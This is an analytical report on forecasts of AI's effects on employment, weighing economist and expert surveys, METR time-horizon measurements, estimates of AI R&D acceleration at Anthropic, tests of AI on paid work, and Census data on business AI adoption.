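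Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. These are probabilities that a panel of experts would pick that scenario as the best match for what happens, so the 14% includes outcomes that fall somewhat short of the description and others that go far beyond it.

Respondents then forecast the American economy, both under each scenario and without assuming any one of them. The main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2050, with economic growth covering the five years before. "AI experts" combines the AI company staff and policy researchers.

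| Group | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid scenario | Annual growth, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

Some of the fall to 55% would happen anyway because the population is ageing. In the slow scenario, economists expect participation of 59.2%. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point gap between this and 55% to rapid AI progress. In today's adult population, that gap would be about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. Even the economists' overall forecast is lower than the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62.2% for 2050.

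In their summary of the study, Karger and colleagues report that the economists' 80% interval for labour force participation in the rapid scenario runs from 45.5 to 61%. The typical economist sees a one-in-ten chance that participation in that scenario will fall below 45.5%. Such a fall would be unprecedented in modern American records and would take tens of millions of people out of the workforce. Adjusted for population, it would still leave 73 people in the labour force for every 100 there now. If Yampolskiy were right about 99% unemployment and the unemployed stopped looking for work, there would be close to one person in the labour force for every 100 there now.

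The economists' other answers show that they did not expect labour to become obsolete while participation stayed high, with people looking for jobs that no longer existed or working for almost nothing. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 is 6%, and they expect the median household's income to rise, after inflation, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000. They also expect the labour share to fall from 55% to 45%, but their growth forecasts imply an economy about 2.3 times as large as in 2025, so workers would earn almost twice as much in total as they do today.

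A few respondents did consider something more drastic. When Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each economist's answers for the rapid scenario and pooled the curves, about 14% of the total lay below 45% participation in 2050. Combined with the 14% chance of the scenario itself, that comes to

0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

This figure is not quite the economists' probability of obsolescence, because it excludes cases where participation collapses after slower AI progress up to 2030. It also includes a participation rate of 44%, at which many people would still be working. The researchers cut the distribution off at 45%, so the published figures don't show how much of the probability falls near 40% and how much near 4%.

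### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

Economists may disagree about future labour force participation because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how much AI of a given capability will affect employment. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mostly from disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition.

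Let Y be the participation rate and S the scenario. The total variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, is then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario had come true. The second is the spread that comes from not knowing the scenario. Each term then splits again, into the uncertainty that each economist admits to and the disagreement between economists. For participation, the four parts are:

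| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The standard deviation for 2050 is 6.7 percentage points. Disagreement about effects alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and disagreement about AI progress alone would produce about 0.3 points. Based on these figures, Cunningham is wrong, at least about economists.

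The comparison is less reliable for 2050, however, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who agree about 2030 may expect quite different things of AI in 2045, and the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economic effects. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that "rapid" has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that barely qualifies and another something far more powerful. Both problems affect the 2030 results much less, and those results also show far more disagreement about effects than about progress.

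The scenario accounts for so little of the variance partly because economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. If a scenario has probability *p* and moves the average forecast by *d* points, it adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. With a probability of 14% and a difference of about 4 points, this is 0.14 × 0.86 × 16, or 1.9, out of a total of 45. If economists believed that rapid progress would cut participation by 50 points, the scenario would add 301, more than everything else combined. The decomposition therefore reflects the fact that economists mostly agree that AI will not end work. It can't show why they disagree with Dorr or Lin, who expect both faster progress and much larger effects.

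### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which took part in the study by Karger and colleagues, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

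To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The question settles when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition, which makes AGI seem nearer than the panel thinks. To remove the condition, multiply by the 80%:

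| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

A straight line between the first two rows gives about 33% by 2046. These products are approximate because they multiply the medians of separate answers, and people who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also give late dates. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median, 2047.

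AGI in this sense could arrive in 2039 without making labour obsolete. The definition leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it while every nurse, plumber and cook kept their job. A machine that costs five times as much as an employee will also replace few employees until its price falls, though computing costs usually do fall. The 20% is best read as the chance that one necessary condition for obsolescence, or most of it, is met by 2039. The chance of obsolescence by then must be lower, unless robotics advances and employers adopt the technology very quickly.

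The panel has raised its estimate of AI's impact. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, members rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-level scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

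The ninth wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The tenth, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, covered health, growth and happiness. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

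Growth of 5% a year doubles an economy in 14 years, which is exceptionally fast for a rich country. But it is far below the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's simulations of an economy where machines do all the work. Even the panel's one-in-ten case is closer to China's growth in its boom years than to 18%.

### Metaculus's forecasts for 2035

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which combines many people's forecasts of the American labour market and updates them continuously. The hub covers the nearer end of the 10-to-20-year period. In the first round, forecasters expected total employment to be about 3% lower by 2035. In its official projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected it to grow by about 3%.

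Most of the expected change is in how jobs are distributed across occupations. Forecasters expect employment to fall by 17.2% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and financial specialists, and to rise by 4.6% in the least exposed. They expect job gains for nurses, restaurant servers and schoolteachers. They also expect unemployment among young people with four-year degrees to rise from 6% to 12%.

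Forecasters also expect the working week to shorten from 38 hours to 34. Together with a 3% fall in the number of workers, this would cut the total hours of human work by about 13% (0.97 × 34/38 ≈ 0.87). Some think even this understates the decline, because people may have less and less to do at work, which Metaculus calls "dark leisure". But the forecasters also expect wages to rise, so people would work less for more money, which is nearly the opposite of their labour becoming obsolete.

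Ľuboš Saloky, one of Metaculus's professional forecasters, expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035 once he includes people who give up looking for work. That is one of the more pessimistic forecasts Metaculus quotes, and roughly nine in ten jobs would remain. The earliest date Musk has given for work becoming optional is also 2035.

### Who answers these surveys

Experts who agree to take part in a survey may think differently from those who refuse. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys (3%), before dropping those who did not fit the criteria. Economists who answered were younger, less often cited and more often European than those who did not, and only two came from the list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the answers for experience and region, which made the forecasts of labour force participation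 somewhat more pessimistic. But reweighting can't correct for differences of opinion, and economists who think the subject is hype have little reason to spend eight hours on the survey.

In the 2023 survey, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than the others.

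Recruiting respondents differently can produce a very different answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of, roughly, junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that their definition was easier to meet because it covered only cognitive tasks. That difference seems too small to explain why their forecasts were at least 17 years earlier than those of the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who believe that AI will soon transform everything are more likely to choose a career in it and to fill in surveys about it. People who work on AI every day may also see things that others miss, and the results can't show which effect is larger.

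Expertise in AI also doesn't bring expertise in labour markets, or vice versa. Superforecasters have the best general track record, but they earned it on short-term questions, and no one's forecasts for 2050 can be checked yet.

### Whether the economic forecasts fit the capability forecasts

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate. Their most common reason was that new technologies take time to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to do. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

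It is reasonable to argue that adoption will lag behind capability, and some of the answers suggest that economists give this argument a lot of weight. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, they expect generative AI to assist with only 62% of working hours in 2050, and superforecasters expect 33%.

Other answers are harder to defend. In the rapid scenario, AI can outdo every paralegal, clerk and freelance programmer by 2030. Economists still expect white-collar jobs to make up 20 to 21% of the labour force in 2050, the same as in 2025, while manual trades and industrial jobs shrink from about 13% to 8%. The scenario also had little effect on which occupations they expected to grow by 2030, though the samples for that question were small. Many of them seem to have taken the historical trend and adjusted it a little. Karger and colleagues raise this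 possibility themselves, because the survey displayed past data prominently next to each question.

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel who answered similar questions in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. The panel's capability forecasts may still underestimate progress. In its eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

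Patrick Molgaard, another of Metaculus's professional forecasters, argues for slow displacement, citing photographic process workers. Their numbers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made the work unnecessary. This is good evidence against a collapse within a year or two. But an occupation that halves every five years loses 94% of its workers in 20 years, which is the interval between the rapid scenario and the 2050 forecasts. To forecast 55% participation, economists must therefore also expect most displaced people to find other work that machines have not taken, as the photographic workers presumably did.

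## Measured AI abilities and projections from them

Survey respondents rely on their own judgment of how quickly AI is improving, but researchers have also measured it by giving AI systems tasks that people have already done. Some forecasters extrapolate from the results. The tests show fast progress, but their results differ widely on how much paid work AI can already do without help.

### How METR measures a time horizon

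The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI runs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% time horizon and *p* the chance of success, the curve is

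ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β × log₂(*h*/*t*)

where β measures how steeply success falls each time a task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, both sides are zero and *p* is 50%. At 80% success the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.7, that is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is smaller, the gap between the two is wider.

An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

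METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a slightly lower figure, 3.1 hours, for an Anthropic model that spring.

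METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### From hours to months

A person works about 167 hours in a month. A 12-hour horizon must double 3.8 times (log₂(167/12)) to reach that length. When it gets there depends on how long each doubling takes.

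METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the 2026 figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The table also includes a doubling time of 12 months, in case progress slows sharply.

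| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 | Month-long tasks at 80% success, starting from 4 hours in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 7 months | May 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 12 months | End of 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

The starting point is also uncertain. If the horizon doubles every four months, a true horizon of 66 hours in February 2026 would have reached a month by July 2026, while a true horizon of 5 hours would not get there until October 2027.

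Every date in the table is earlier than 2036, whichever doubling time is used. A forecast about the next 10 to 20 years therefore depends much more on whether the trend will continue at all, and on whether an AI that can do METR's month-long tasks could do people's jobs.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a common view that growth will speed up because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. Each doubling would then come faster than the last. *METR Time Horizons*, however, expects slower growth by 2027. Companies have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, but they can't keep up that pace once it uses much of their computing budget.

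Equal proportional increases in task length may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, AI covered most of the easier range between GPT-4 (4 minutes, March 2023) and o1 (40 minutes, December 2024). More recent growth was on harder tasks, so this effect can't account for it. But a forecaster who fits one line to all the models is averaging steps of quite different difficulty.

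The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects more broadly that a benchmark can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If so, a statement such as "progress has doubled in pace" has no clear meaning. This objection applies less to time horizons than to most scores, because an hour of human work has a meaning and a price outside the test.

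METR gives three reasons why long horizons don't imply that AI can automate jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, who are much slower than an employee who knows it. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic checks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that few of the tasks penalise mistakes and none involves other people or AI agents. He also considers the human sample far too small and too close to METR's circle.

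### The pace of progress at Anthropic

All the dates in the table would be too late if AI sped up AI research. METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on unreleased models and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

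METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

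That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have been catching up with other developers. By redrawing the graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, showed that the data also fit a single jump from the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate.

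METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, METR's 80% is too high, but METR could still be right about training compute, since companies can also spend more on staff and experiments.

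Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model gave a much larger estimate, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that is right, the rest of the research process must be slowing them down a great deal, because progress has only doubled. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that didn't rely on self-reports. It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence of how much the newer model helps, though only on one task with a measurable goal.

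METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

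The estimate still counts as evidence despite the redactions, because METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that evidence was missing. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as reporting no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, then adding that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A reader who sees only the index should therefore be less sure of a doubling than METR is.

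### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, relied heavily on METR's report when it brought its forecasts forward on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the head of Anthropic has called for one and several rivals have backed him.

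The group used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| What the method extends or assumes | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The rising benefit to software research from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
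| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that AI research can accelerate without more hardware | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the six methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate for the company, so their similar dates are not independent confirmation. If Anthropic's employees exaggerate, or the index overstates recent gains, several rows will be wrong at the same time.

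The full model shows how much depends on a single number. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

With the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, the same calculation gives 1.3. Reaching 1.7 by November was very unlikely in the group's model, with less than a 4% chance even under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member. Keeping only the simulated futures that reach 1.7 therefore discards at least 24 out of 25 and leaves those in which AI speeds up research most.

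When a result is this surprising, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance of being real, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance that it is real is

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

That is six times the starting figure, but still far from certain. The group could fairly reply that its old model deserved less trust than this calculation assumes, and that its members also used other evidence. The group also acknowledges that the analysis was quick and may contain errors.

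The same forecasters had been much less certain in August, three months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when AI would replace a leading company's programmers, which is an easier milestone. Their median dates ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. They said they had stopped relying on time horizons alone because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

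The forecast for white-collar work covers only the desk work that AI could do, so labour would not become obsolete in 2027 even if the forecast is right.

### Tests on paid work

Several groups have tested AI directly on tasks from people's jobs. In the broadest test, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and kept only those with a substantial written component where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. Workers with experience of each task then rated answers from 41 models from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A score of 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements and needed no editing.

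Across all models, 60% of answers reached that standard, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers that met the minimum standard rose from about 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025. The failure rate is halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If 30% of answers failed in mid-2025 and that rate halves every two and a half years, about 7% will fail at the end of 2030. Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97% success by 2030, depending on task length, and 78 to 91% for work better than the average person's.

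They call this an upper bound because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace. Even a 93% success rate is less useful than it seems for replacing a worker. If a job includes 20 such tasks a week, the AI's chance of getting them all right is 0.93^20, or 23%, assuming errors are independent. Someone who knows the job must still find the mistakes. The raters also saw written tasks that included the necessary information, whereas much of an office job consists of finding out what the task is.

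In this study, a tenfold increase in task length cut the success rate by only about 7 percentage points, so β in METR's formula would be 0.08. A curve this flat makes time horizons almost meaningless. The published equation for all the models together gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is a harder test. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered, and count it as a success only if a client would find it at least as good.

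The best AI agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index began. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the July 2026 results, Fable 5 completed 15.8% and Opus 4.8, in second place, completed 8.3%. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up, since the newer models had more professional software and a second AI that criticised their drafts.

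Any date projected from these two results is hard to defend because it depends on how the success rate is assumed to grow. The rise took about eight months. If the odds of success keep multiplying at that rate, AI will complete 58% of projects by March 2027 and 91% by November 2027. If the percentage rises in a straight line instead, it won't reach 90% until 2030.

Cost is another obstacle for now. Freelancers earned a little under $600 per project on average, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each attempt. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable piece of work would cost about $950, because the client also pays for the failures. Checking the results would add to that cost, and it is difficult to automate. An AI judge set to match human ratings of earlier models accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as people did.

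In this test, too, success did not fall as projects got longer. Some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, were beyond every model, while models did some jobs in minutes that take a person hours. A forecast that AI will handle month-long projects by 2028 therefore doesn't imply that it will handle the ten-minute ones.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a small test that Epoch AI ran on its own staff's work in November 2026. None of the six recent models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and missed the most important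 findings. A research group is not a typical employer, but a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 assumes that AI will soon have the research skills these models lacked.

### Benchmark trends and use inside AI companies

Naam disputes the forecasts for 2027, arguing that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their agents succeed at tasks their staff give them. From these figures, Naam calculates that Google's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmark scores put these lengths at roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

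Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people unfamiliar with the project. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four. If real use improved as quickly as the benchmarks, even a 41-fold gap would put it less than two years behind (5.4 doublings at four months each). Naam's more important claim is that real use is improving more slowly than the benchmarks, so the gap is growing.

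OpenAI's figures partly support him. *Research acceleration* gives the company's success rates for tasks in two ranges of length. The last two rows below come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, taking the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
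| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. These estimates are rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies well below the range of the data, but the October figure agrees with Naam's. On METR's tasks, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. In OpenAI's daily work, agents seem to be succeeding at some longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

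The slow row is more relevant to labour obsolescence. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a researcher hours, but she still has to check its work and redo what failed. A company can run an agent several times and keep the best result. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 88% of the time. But in METR's results, GPT-5 failed on about a third of tasks however often it tried, which suggests that repeated attempts help less than this calculation implies.

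Success rates at a fixed task length may understate progress, however, because people give an assistant harder work as it improves. A "three-hour task" in October may have been harder than one in March. Naam adjusted for ambiguous and impossible tasks, but that kind of adjustment cannot fully correct for researchers who have become more ambitious.

### Work that is hard to check

Benchmarks may also exaggerate AI's abilities because of how companies train it. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because people may not know for years whether the choice was good. METR's November tests included some work that is hard to check. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than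 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from OpenAI don't support a simple rule that AI masters whatever a computer can mark and fails at everything else. Agents there succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. They managed 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Code is supposed to be the easy case, but perhaps people judge a memo more leniently than a program, which either runs or doesn't.

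The most important unknown in these projections is probably how well skill at checkable work carries over to work that is harder to check. If it carries over well, the results in mathematics and programming are an early sign of what will happen to most office work. If it doesn't, AI could reach month-long horizons on METR's tasks and still need people to decide what to do and judge whether it was done properly.

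### Erdil's case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Life after work* with Barnett and Besiroglu, thinks AI will eventually do nearly all work but that this will take decades. In 2025 he estimated that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave his reasons in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. AI progress since then has weakened some of his arguments more than others.

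He argued that AI had mastered things people find hard, such as difficult mathematics, but lacked abilities people take for granted, such as carrying out a long plan or using a computer competently. His point about long plans is now largely out of date, at least in software. The leading model could do tasks of about 40 minutes at the start of 2025, and about 12 hours 14 months later. The rest of his argument has held up better, since agents still fail at about five in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, partly because they operate the software poorly.

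Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could set off an explosion of progress by themselves, because research depends on experiments that need computing power. METR's report counts against the strong version of this view, since Anthropic seems to have sped up considerably without a matching acceleration in training compute. But the report doesn't settle the question, because most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers, and a shortage of computing power might start to limit progress only when AI does most of the research itself.

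Erdil's argument about scale is the least affected. The computing power behind AI has grown several-fold a year because companies have multiplied their spending, and they can't keep doing that for decades without using up most of the economy's resources. If the remaining abilities need many more such increases, progress will slow before AI acquires them. The tests so far can't show how many more are needed. Erdil's median date of 2045 for remote work is also sooner than "multi-decade" suggests. It falls just inside the 20-year period, though physical work and adoption by employers could take longer.

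## AI and robots in workplaces so far

Tests of AI's abilities show much faster change than employment statistics do. About a quarter of American businesses and half of employees now use AI, yet unemployment is only 4%. Workplace data are the most direct evidence of AI use, but AI's effects are hard to separate from those of interest rates, trade policy and an ageing population.

### How many businesses and employees use AI

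The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the newest results, 25.0% were using AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. The survey counts a business as using AI if it did so in any business function in the past two weeks. A shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot therefore counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centre.

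Changes in the survey's wording make the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it broadened the question, measured use jumped from about 10% to 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). An executive order then led the bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" from 19 October 2026 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the next results, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% and "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2% (International Business Times, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Among businesses that gave a definite answer, use rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the fall in "yes" answers may only reflect confusion about the new name.

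Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages of recent surveys, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

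Other ways of counting produce much higher figures:

| What counts as use | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25% | Late 2026 |
| A business paid for an AI product or service | Over 50% | September 2026 |
| An employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| An employee uses AI at least weekly | 28% | Published October 2026 |
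| An employee uses AI at work daily | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |

The payments figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The polling company Gallup asked employees how often they use AI, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) gives the yearly and daily figures. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives the weekly figure, which comes from a study by Gallup and two partners.

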